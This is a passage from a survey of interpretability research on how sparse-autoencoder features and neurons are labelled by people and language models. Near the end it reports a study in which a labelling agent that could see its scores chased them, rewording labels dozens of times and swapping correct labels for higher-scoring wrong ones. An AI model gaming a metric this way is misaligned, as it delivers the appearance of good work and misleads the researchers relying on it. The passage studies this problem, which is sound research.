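Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Absorption could explain some of the drop, since it is also more common in wider SAEs. A study of TopK SAEs points to a different cause, competition between features. A TopK SAE scores every feature on each input, keeps the `k` features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore be set to zero because other features' scores have risen above its own, even if its own score has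 hardly changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features still fired. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of `k`. Raising `k` from 32 to 128 reduced the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width made almost no difference. Features nearest the cutoff stopped firing on 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Rewarding features during training for keeping their rank under paraphrase raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

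These results are the opposite of Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active features. The studies differ in several ways that might explain this. The TopK result concerns rare features in SAEs with at most 12,288 features, while Tian and colleagues' largest SAEs give each feature its own threshold, so features don't compete for places. But their smaller comparison included TopK SAEs and showed roughly the same trends as the large ones, though with a lot of noise. Competition at the cutoff does keep some features in TopK SAEs from activating, but it doesn't explain why sensitivity falls with width.

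Paraphrasing is a harsher test for some features than for others. A feature that detects a particular word, for example, should stop firing when a paraphrase removes that word. "Rare" here means firing on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, so the "density" feature, which fires on 0.384% of tokens, would have been too rare to include.

### Many features with one name

A label can be accurate, without exceptions, and still fail to say which feature it belongs to. The main evidence for this is McCann's collection of 722 human-labelled features, in which a label leaves about seven candidates on average. That figure comes from adding up the ambiguity in each label. If `n` of the `N` features share a label, it contributes

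`(n / N) × log2(n)`

A label given to only one feature contributes nothing, because log2(1) is 0. "Plural nouns", with 101 features, contributes (101/722) × log2(101), or about 0.93 bits. "Plural animate nouns", with 36, contributes another 0.26 bits. The contributions from all the labels add up to the 2.85 bits missing from the labels.

The label "plural nouns" therefore accounts for a third of the ambiguity. Without the 101 features that share it, the same calculation gives about 2.2 bits, or fewer than five candidates. The average also describes few features well, because 129 features have a label to themselves and each "plural nouns" feature is one of 101 candidates.

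The features probably overlap so much partly because they come from a project that traced how two models do specific tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. That task requires tracking whether the subject is plural, so a collection of the features involved will include many that represent "plural nouns". McCann's sample size is also slightly unclear, because the stated counts for the two models add up to 747, and removing the one duplicate mentioned leaves 746, not 722.

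The calculation also pools features from two models and many layers, but anyone who opens a feature's page already knows its model and layer. Knowing these would remove much of the ambiguity, because the 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 layers and 60 of the 106 repeated labels occur in more than one layer. Some ambiguity would remain for two groups of features, ten labeled "she" and nine labeled "he", because each group is in a single place in one model.

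McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect the problem. For a feature `f`, it works as follows:

1. Find the other features whose firings overlap most with those of `f`.
2. For each such neighbour `g`, collect some texts on which `f` fires and `g` does not, and some on which `g` fires and `f` does not.
3. Give the scorer the label of `f` and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
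4. Count how often the scorer gives the higher probability to the text that really activates `f`.

A score of 0.5 means the label doesn't help separate the feature from its neighbours. For example, if two features fire on plural nouns, one only in algebra and one only in recipes, the label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 for either. The label "plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 1 for the algebra feature. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the procedure takes about 32 times as much computation as ordinary detection scoring. McCann has not yet run it on any features.

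An alternative in the same paper divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This needs no new calls to a language model, but an explainer can easily avoid the penalty by rewording a label without adding information, for example by writing "nouns in the plural" instead of "plural nouns".

McCann also offers a proof that detection scoring cannot reveal shared labels, but it applies only to features that fire on exactly the same texts. If two such features have the same label, any score that depends only on the label and the firings must be the same for both. No label about firing could separate them, and the discrimination score couldn't be calculated for them either, since there would be no texts on which only one of them fires. When the firings differ, ordinary detection can catch part of the problem. For example, "plural nouns" would score badly for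 the algebra feature if the test included plural nouns from recipes. The main weakness is therefore the choice of test texts, which rarely include near misses of this kind.

### Whether polysemantic neurons are really jumbles

Polysemanticity is the oldest reason to doubt that one label can fit a feature. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took such neurons as evidence for superposition, and much of the case for SAEs depends on that interpretation.

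In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that what looked like arbitrary mixtures were mostly related things whose connection the researchers had missed. Cammarata helped to publish some of the original evidence for such mixtures and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence of letters. Another neuron responds to the Titanic, and its apparently unrelated firings often came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

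Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in such models. Counting poles slightly overstates how well single labels fit neurons, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two clean poles but needs two descriptions. Cammarata also says that the figure depends on how many of the weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

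The companion study by Tigges and colleagues examines what neurons are used for by tracing which earlier neurons cause a firing and which later neurons use it. Firings with similar connections are grouped into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Two firings that look unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode if their connections are similar, so this is a sensible way to check whether a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things really has several roles. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

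AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- **Prediction:** given a description, a language model could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation:** switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Replacing its strong activations with ones predicted from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
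- **Writing new text:** text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a label that is too broad or incomplete can also score well. Almost no random passage mentions Colorado, so if a neuron responds to Colorado, a scorer would do nearly as well with the label "American states" as with "Colorado". The test is also poor at detecting secondary meanings. The study describes a Colorado neuron that in rare cases responds to tornadoes, and a description that left out the tornadoes could still be right about nearly every passage. The simulation result is harder to get with a vague description, because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token, but it covers only strong activations. Text that produces a record activation shows that the description contains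 the right idea, but not what else the neuron responds to.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in networks being easy to read, though the essay is presented as a working hypothesis and its estimates come with caveats. Independent tests are only starting. inneratom-ai, which questioned in a replication how few neurons a model needs, has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim. The replication suggests that a model wouldn't be easy to follow even if each neuron had only one job. For the same small loss of accuracy, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons on each token and the largest about 286,000.

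Shone and Dunlap's evidence about neurons' outputs gives Goodfire's view some support. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A single label based on inputs may still fail, however. For example, the existing automatic description of their "John" neuron doesn't mention the name.

The case for superposition starts from the number of things a model has to represent. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat it as established that a neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. They add that even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove the problem, because features in different layers communicate through the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there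 are features, so connections between features overlap, and some link unrelated features. Their paper came out in August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay, and their argument from the size of the residual stream doesn't depend on the old examples that he reinterprets.

Both sides could be partly right. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained model with no spare capacity probably has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is correct, researchers could label neurons directly but would still need SAEs or something similar for the residual stream, the source of many features in public databases.

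The evidence so far favours a modest version of Goodfire's claim, namely that a neuron's strong firings in recent models usually share a theme. This supports using short labels but leaves many exceptions. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so if Cammarata's estimate held there and one in ten lacked a single main function, about 130,000 would need a longer description.

### Giving a feature more than one label

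The obvious response is to allow longer descriptions. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for an image network by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They had images in which people had marked the location of 1,105 concepts, such as "water" or "blue". For each neuron, they searched for the formula whose marked area best matched the area where the neuron was most active, measured by

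`IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (area where either holds)`

The single concept that best matched one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17. The neuron detects sports grounds, and "bullring" was only the nearest match on the list. Across the whole layer, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, a large relative improvement. On average, though, a neuron's active area and the area its formula described still overlapped in only about a tenth of their combined area.

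Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic. Another 28 neurons are early evidence for Cammarata's argument, because their formulas looked like a jumble but their images had something visible in common. For example, "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" described vertical rails, which were not on the list. Someone who read only the formulas would have classed 53% of the neurons as polysemantic.

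Formulas of this kind need a fixed list of concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* replaces the list with a language model. For each feature, the method takes 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation and sorts them into five groups by meaning. The language model then writes one label for each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. If the five labels have similar meanings, the feature probably has one theme. If they differ widely, the method classes the feature as polysemantic.

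The method's main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI's earlier study had marked as possibly having a single meaning. Its new labels include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. These may not all be separate meanings, a doubt Cammarata also raises about other neurons. For example, the phrase "a few years" contains an indefinite article, a quantity and a period of time.

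The grouping may also make a feature look more varied than it is. The method groups excerpts of up to 512 tokens by subject, so a feature for plural nouns could produce one group about sport, one about cooking and three about other subjects. The excerpts mark the most active tokens, so a careful explainer might label all five groups "plural nouns", but a careless one would label each group by its subject.

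To test the labels, the researchers had a language model write texts to match each one and compared the feature's activation on them with its activation on ordinary text. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the feature more than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. They repeated the test with labels written from random groups of sentences and with labels taken from other features:

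| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the normal method | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other features | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The genuine labels clearly contain information. But five attempts give a method five chances to be right, and the best of five labels from the wrong features scores about 0.65, as well as the average genuine label. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65 rather than 0.5. Someone reading a feature's page would see all five labels without knowing which was best, so the averages are more relevant to that reader: 0.65 for genuine labels and 0.52 for labels from the wrong features.

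## When a person writes the label

A label can be poor even when the feature has a single meaning and the examples are good, because someone still has to interpret the examples. Language models now write most labels, but people wrote many of the early ones, and researchers still use human judgments to check automatic methods.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave annotators a typical version of the task, using SAE features and neurons from Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each feature, a page listed the tokens on which it fired most strongly, then the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was switched off. Below these were example passages with active tokens shaded blue, darker for stronger activation. The annotator wrote a description and gave the feature two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how interpretable it was and one for how complex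 its meaning was.

Randomly chosen SAE features got an average interpretability rating of 52.8, and randomly chosen neurons got 32.6. These ratings measure how clear the pattern seemed to the annotator, so a feature can get a high rating even if the annotator's description of it is wrong.

### Confirmation bias

A person who reads twenty passages will usually form a guess after the first few and read the rest with that guess in mind. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and notice evidence for what one already believes and to overlook or explain away evidence against it.

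Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns, and the first three of the twenty passages shown to a reader are about senators, voters and tax cuts. The reader guesses "politics". The fourth passage is about airlines negotiating with their pilots, which seems political enough to someone already thinking about politics. The fifth is about football fans protesting outside a stadium, and the reader counts that as political too. The reader can get through all twenty passages this way without finding one that clearly contradicts the guess.

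Other sentences could separate the two ideas:

| Text | If the feature detects politics | If it detects plural nouns |
|---|---|---|
| The senators rejected both bills. | Fires | Fires |
| The president signed the treaty. | Fires | Stays at zero |
| She peeled the carrots. | Stays at zero | Fires |

A reader who hopes to confirm the guess "politics" will probably try a sentence like the one about senators, see the feature fire and become more confident. The sentences about the treaty and the carrots could refute the guess, but the reader has to think of trying them. The bias can also affect the final wording, when the reader leaves out an awkward exception to keep the label short.

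A wrong label can come from a poor sample rather than from confirmation bias. If all twenty passages had been about senators, "politics" would have been a reasonable label for them.

No experiment appears to have isolated confirmation bias in feature naming. Psychologists have found it in many other tasks, so it is reasonable to expect it here. A fairly simple direct test would have two groups label the same feature from the same twenty passages, with one group reading the political passages first and the other reading the recipes first. If the labels tended to match whichever passages came first, people's early guesses would be influencing how they read the rest.

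Existing studies measure people's mistakes, their disagreements and their success at predicting activations. Confirmation bias could affect all of these, but so could haste, unclear instructions or a feature that has no short description.

### Topics instead of grammar

The "politics" example is based on an error that Marks and colleagues noticed among their annotators, who often named the subject of the passages, as in "text about politics", and missed a grammatical pattern such as "plural nouns". The paper calls this error common but gives no rate.

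Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. Marks and colleagues recruited the annotators, whom they call crowdworkers, from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. The annotators also had the information they needed, because the page shaded the active tokens. In the invented example, someone who looked only at the shaded words "senators", "pilots" and "fans" might well notice the plurals, while someone who read each passage for its meaning would notice the news stories. Marks and colleagues suggest testing different instructions, which might fix much of the problem.

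Human judgments can still be good enough for a coarse decision. In the same paper, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. They inspected the 67 features that best explained its performance and switched off the 55 that they judged irrelevant to profession. They then tested it on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

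| Classifier | Matches the person's profession | Matches the person's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Without the 55 features chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Without the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% |

Choosing features by reading about them worked as well as choosing them with labelled data on gender. But the researchers only had to decide whether each feature was relevant to someone's profession, so they could have confused a feature for female names with one for female pronouns and still made the right choice.

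### How far labellers agree

If several people label the same unit separately, their disagreements give some idea of how much a label depends on who wrote it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) is probably the largest effort of this kind in the early literature on image models. To train their new automatic labelling method, MILAN, Evan Hernandez and colleagues had three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons in seven image models, collecting 60,000 descriptions in all.

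The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a short qualification test. For each neuron, they saw the 15 images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised the contents of those regions in one sentence. The instructions warned that the regions might show one thing or several. In early trials, people took about 30 seconds per neuron, or two seconds per image, including writing the answer. The form gave them no way to test the neuron on another image.

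The study measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses BERT to compare the words of two sentences by meaning. Identical sentences score 1, and on the usual rescaled version unrelated sentences score around 0. The average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven models. These figures are low, but they partly reflect differences in wording, as the study's own examples show:

| What three people wrote about one neuron | Main difference |
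|---|---|
| "the legs of animals"; "legs of birds and animals"; "upper portion of animal legs" | Precision |
| "whiskers of animals and flowers"; "items with many thin lines in a row"; "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" | Objects or shapes |
| "chains, poles and animals"; "long, thin objects"; "brown snakes" | How far to generalise |

The descriptions of animal legs would work equally well for most purposes. But showing the network a picture of a pencil would be a good way to choose between "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", since the feature should respond only if the first label is right. Annotators were not asked to make such checks, because the study was meant to collect training data rather than test individual labels.

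High agreement wouldn't have proved the labels right either, because all three people saw the same 15 images and could have made the same mistake. Three readers of the passages about senators and pilots, for example, might all choose the wrong label, "politics".

### How well people predict a unit's response

Another way to test people's understanding of a unit is to ask them to predict what it will do rather than label it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet, an older image model, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with experience of such networks did no better than people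 without it.

Accuracy depended heavily on the number and kind of examples. With one strongly activating image, it was 73%. Adding more images helped, and so did adding weakly activating ones, which three participants singled out as important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues were sometimes surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and couldn't explain how those participants had done it. People can apparently recognise what a unit responds to even when it has no obvious name.

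Researchers can also generate artificial images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, hoping to show exactly what it detects. People using these images reached 82% accuracy, well below the result for natural images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then asked people which of two patches would change a unit's activation more when covered. The artificial images again had no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives.

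The test behind the 92% figure was easy because the new images also came from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a larger version with 767 units from nine image models and more than 1,900 participants. On the easy test, people were right about 80% of the time. For two of the models, the researchers then kept the same extreme reference images but used less extreme test images. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not always easy to predict with the less extreme images.

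The researchers considered whether the test had become unfair because the less extreme images formed a separate group with a different meaning. They found no sign of separate groups, since the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But a smooth distribution doesn't guarantee a constant meaning, and one of the two models was a ResNet-50, the type of network that contains Oikarinen and Weng's skiing-and-dogs neuron. Whether or not the meaning changed, people who had studied only the extreme images couldn't predict the unit's ordinary behaviour nearly as well.

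These older experiments tested units in image networks, not SAE features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of SAE features from an image model, using photographs of birds. Participants saw five strongly activating photographs for each of two features. Each photograph was overlaid with a grid of 16 squares, and each square was marked as having low, medium or high activation. After describing the feature, participants predicted the activation of every square in ten more photographs, five strongly activating and five random.

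The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect prediction would score 1:

| Feature | Average score | Standard deviation between participants |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Most participants identified the right concept, but they varied a lot in how well they could apply it. Some of the random photographs had no activation in any square, and only 7 participants recognised all or nearly all of these. Those 7 had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This suggests that a specific label is particularly useful for predicting when a feature will *not* fire, although people who write careful descriptions may be more careful at everything.

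The averages probably overstate how well people describe features. The study dropped 5 of its 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which excluded some people who had failed at the task being studied. Two features are also too few to represent a dictionary of thousands, and both were among the most strongly activating and had simple names. Chiaburu and colleagues limited the survey to two because even two features took participants 25 minutes on average.

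One survey participant wrote about the water feature that the model was "again" attending to the animal's surroundings, apparently carrying over an idea from the branches feature. This looks a little like confirmation bias, but it could equally be a sensible attempt to find something the two features share, since every photograph showed a bird and both water and branches surround birds.

### Names that promise too much

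A labeller can also choose a name that goes beyond the evidence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott described this problem in early AI programs in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers would give part of a program a name such as "UNDERSTAND" and then treat the name as evidence that the program understood something. In a passage quoted by *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott calls such names "wishful mnemonics" and warns that they mislead the programmer most of all. He recommends that the programmer call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone can be convinced that it carries out some part of understanding.

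McDermott's warning applies only partly to features. The programmer he described named a program for what it was meant to do, while a person who labels a feature has usually looked at what it does. Each SAE feature also has a neutral name, its number, before anyone labels it. If a feature fires on passages about lies and fraud, a labeller has good grounds for calling it "text about deception".

When a writer shortens the label "fires on stories about fraud" to "deception", a reader may take any activation as a sign that the model is deceiving someone, which the passages that activate the feature don't show. "Guilt" is just as ambiguous, because it could refer to criminal verdicts, remorseful characters in fiction or some state of the model itself. McDermott's advice suggests checking a label by replacing it with a number and a description of what the feature fires on. "The deception feature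 fired while the model was answering" sounds alarming, but a reader of "feature 1234, which fires on stories about fraud, fired while the model was answering" would naturally ask whether the conversation was about fraud.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that being able to label a feature doesn't mean the label describes its role in the model's computation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes the same argument about neurons, and cites evidence that removing apparently meaningful neurons can have little or no effect on a model's performance. There may also be no suitable word for a feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) cautions against assuming that a model divides the world into categories familiar to people. A labeller who has to choose a familiar word will pick the closest one, even without meaning to exaggerate.

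### Reducing the errors

Researchers have several ways to guard against these errors, but little evidence about how much each one improves labels. The simplest is to have several people label a feature without seeing one another's answers, so that one person's early guess doesn't influence the others. This also produces rival descriptions, and testing where they differ is more informative than choosing the most popular one. But independent labellers won't catch a mistake that the examples lead them all to make.

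Blind labelling limits the influence of the labeller's expectations. A person who knows that a feature came from a search for deception will more easily see deception in the examples, so the researcher should withhold that information and any existing label. The researcher can also mix in sets of randomly chosen examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with BERT, to see how often people find patterns that aren't there.

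The form should also make it easy to answer that there is no pattern. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) combined this with independent labelling. Five annotators looked at each set of six images, and the form asked them to say whether the images shared a pattern and how confident they were, and to give a description.

The most direct remedy for confirmation bias is to require the labeller to search for counterexamples, which people tend not to look for. The labeller should try texts that fit the label but differ from the examples, and texts that resemble the examples but don't fit the label. For "politics", the sentence about the treaty is a text of the first kind, and a sentence about carrots or football fans is one of the second.

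*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) shows why the non-matching cases matter. It tested machine-derived labels for neurons in an image network on new images:

| Label | Matching images that activated the neuron | Other images that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 91% | 28% |
| Faucet, flusher | 97% | 78% |
| Central reservation | 98% | 90% |

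The neuron labeled "central reservation", the strip between two sides of a road, fires on nearly everything, so someone who tested only matching images would conclude that its label was the best of these. The label contains some information, since the neuron's average activation was about twice as high on matching images, but it doesn't predict well whether the neuron will fire.

Finally, labellers should keep their notes about doubts and exceptions alongside the short label. In the bird study, one participant linked the branches feature to the area around the bird's body and wrote that it might relate to the bird's habitat or size. A database that stored only "branches" would lose both alternatives. If the feature later fired on a photograph with no branches, the note would give a researcher two other explanations to test.

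## When a language model writes the label

A language model that labels features usually has even less evidence than a human annotator. It receives one prompt containing a few dozen short passages and returns a single description, without testing the feature on text of its own.

### From passages to a label

One widely used pipeline is Delphi, an open-source library from EleutherAI. Paulo and colleagues describe how it labels a feature:

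1. Delphi runs a large body of text through the model and records where the feature fires.
2. It selects 40 passages of 32 tokens each in which the feature fires.
3. It puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires, and lists those tokens with their activations after each passage.
4. It sends the passages to the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B in the paper) with instructions and a few worked examples.
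5. It takes the last line of the reply as the label.

For a feature that fires on plural nouns, part of the prompt might look like this (the passages are invented):

```
Example 1: the <<senators>> rejected both <<bills>> on Tuesday
Activations: ("senators", 8), ("bills", 6)

Example 2: a dispute between the airline and its <<pilots>>
Activations: ("pilots", 7)
```

Under the prompt's instructions, the explainer must briefly describe what the examples have in common, summarising the pattern rather than listing the important tokens. It must not mention the brackets or give several possible interpretations. If "politics" and "plural nouns" both seem to fit, the explainer therefore has to pick one, and the reader doesn't learn that the other was plausible. The prompt also lacks an option to answer that there is no pattern, which forms for human labellers sometimes include.

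One of the worked examples pairs three passages containing idioms such as "over the moon" with the sample answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Three short passages are very little evidence for the part about positive sentiment, so an explainer that imitates this answer may add conditions that the feature doesn't have.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that this method costs only about $200 per million features. But the explainer's input includes no text on which the feature is inactive, and in the standard version it also leaves out the tokens that the feature promotes. The explainer also can't test the label it proposes.

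### How 19 of 50 labels failed

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked in a mentoring programme for AI safety research, checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The explainer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. They required a label to:

- account for most of the feature's firings;
- take no more than one or two brief sentences;
- allow for edge cases and weak firings;
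- have clear boundaries;
- mention the feature's effect on the output if that effect is clear.

Nineteen labels (38%) failed at least one of these criteria:

| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | For feature 20, Delphi gave a long list of tokens and missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed that the feature concerns output | 7 | For feature 11, Delphi described the input, but the feature anticipates a next word related to applications |
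| Factually wrong | 2 | Delphi labelled feature 36 "short substrings", but it fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | Delphi used 89 words on feature 44, listing days and time ranges, where the pattern is "temporal information in formal event announcements" |

Parkhamchuk and Payne call the failures in the top row "sensitivity failures". These failures are faults in the label, whereas the sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured is a property of the feature.

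The 38% failure rate includes labels that weren't false. Only nine labels, or 18%, were wrong about when the feature fires, counting those that were too broad or too narrow. Another seven may have described the firings adequately but would mislead someone who wanted to know what the feature does. The remaining three were correct but impractical. Because the sample is small, the failure rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. A stronger explainer might do better, but it would have trouble fixing the seven misleading labels without seeing the tokens those features promote.

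### An agent, a pipeline and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model that works over many steps and can use tools. It could read passages from any part of the activation range, look up the promoted tokens, steer the model and calculate a label's score. It could also write new text to check whether the feature fired. For a feature that responds to recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" alone made it fire.

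The agent did better on some features where Delphi had failed. Delphi had labelled feature 6 as the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. The agent also found that feature 20 responds to paragraph breaks. However, it cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so labelling all 16,384 features would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000.

For comparison, human experts in interpretability labelled features using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own text and steer the model. They wrote their labels to satisfy the five criteria. The study scored all three sets of labels on the same 27 features:

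| Labels written by | Average | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 83.8% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

Fuzzing is like detection, except that the scorer judges marked tokens rather than whole passages. The embedding score measures how similar the label is in meaning to each passage. Guessing gives about 50% on all three.

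Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two explanations for why experts with better tools got the worst scores. One is that the scorer, which was also Haiku 4.5, handles qualified labels badly. The clearest case is Feature 1, where Delphi's label was "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. A careful reader using the human label would have recognised nearly every passage that matched Delphi's label, and the extra phrases are too rare in random text to cause many false alarms. So the low score looks like the scorer's mistake rather than the expert's.

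Feature 7 supports the same explanation. Its human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, held up when the researchers tested it by hand but scored only 30.5% on detection. A useless label should score about 50%, so the scorer seems to have applied this one roughly backwards. The embedding scores also fit this explanation. They don't depend on a scorer applying the label, and the experts' labels were only 1.6 points behind on them. However, a label can score well on embedding just by being about the right subject.

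The other explanation is that many features have no clean description, so every accurate label is either complicated or incomplete. The study grouped the features by how much of their total activation came from their most common token:

| Share from the most common token | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
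| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Scores fall for every method as activation spreads over more tokens, perhaps because those features are harder to describe. But that difficulty doesn't explain why the experts did worse than Delphi. Their deficit is largest, at 19.5 points, for features dominated by a single token, which should be the easiest to describe. I think the scorer is a better explanation for the experts' low scores. Most rows have only five features, so neither explanation is secure.

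Some of the human labels may also have been wrong, since only the people running the study judged them to be better. Human labels don't always score badly. In 2024, EleutherAI had one researcher label 35 GPT-2 features, and those labels scored about as well as language models' labels. That researcher wasn't following the five criteria, and EleutherAI already noted then that labels people find good might need a different kind of score.

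### How the agent came to chase the score

The agent could see its own scores, and this changed how it worked. On feature 7, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times trying for a 2% improvement, without investigating the feature further. In several runs, it reached a correct label partway through and replaced it with a worse one.

The agent rarely used steering, although Parkhamchuk and Payne had added that tool specifically to find features that concern output. Steering results don't raise detection or fuzzing scores. About 15% of the features they examined concerned output, and every automated method mislabelled them. For feature 11, the correct human label scored 55% on detection and Delphi's incorrect one scored 85.5%, so an agent could score higher by ignoring the output.

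The researchers also contributed to the drift by revising the agent's instructions. Its labels came to resemble Delphi's, because that style scored well, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 across features. Finally, the researchers wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label. It outscored both Delphi and the agent. They concluded that everything they tried was moving towards gaming the score rather than producing better labels.

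The agent also tended to forget what it had found early in its runs, which were 60,000 to 350,000 tokens long. Letting it save notes and reread them before writing the final label consistently helped.

### Common weaknesses of explainers

A language model receives whole tokens rather than letters, so it has to recall how a token is spelled. This makes a pattern such as "ends in u" hard to notice from a handful of examples. Kim and colleagues looked for labels that missed a shared word fragment or other surface pattern, and found 16 among 233 features from Gemma-2-9B. The 233 were not a random sample, so the rate of 7% is only a rough guide. People have trouble with these patterns too, and one of the experts in the study found them easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

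**Lists of tokens.** Delphi's instructions discourage lists, but explainers still write them, as in the 89-word label for feature 44. A list can match every passage in the prompt without stating the general pattern, so the reader has to guess how the feature responds to new text. A reader given the label "Monday, Tuesday and Friday" can't tell whether the feature also fires on Sunday.

**Vague breadth.** The opposite fault is a label so general that it hardly excludes anything. Paulo and colleagues print a random selection of labels, one of which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" and goes on to add organisations, presentations and "varied applications and contexts". Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also find that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore multiple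 meanings. To correct this, they test labels on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

He and colleagues measured how often a label is good enough to write from. For each of 300 features per layer, a language model read only the label and wrote ten sentences meant to activate the feature. A sentence counted as a success if it pushed the feature above half of its recorded maximum. The table gives the success rates for labels from Neuronpedia, in two layers of each model:

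| Explainer | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
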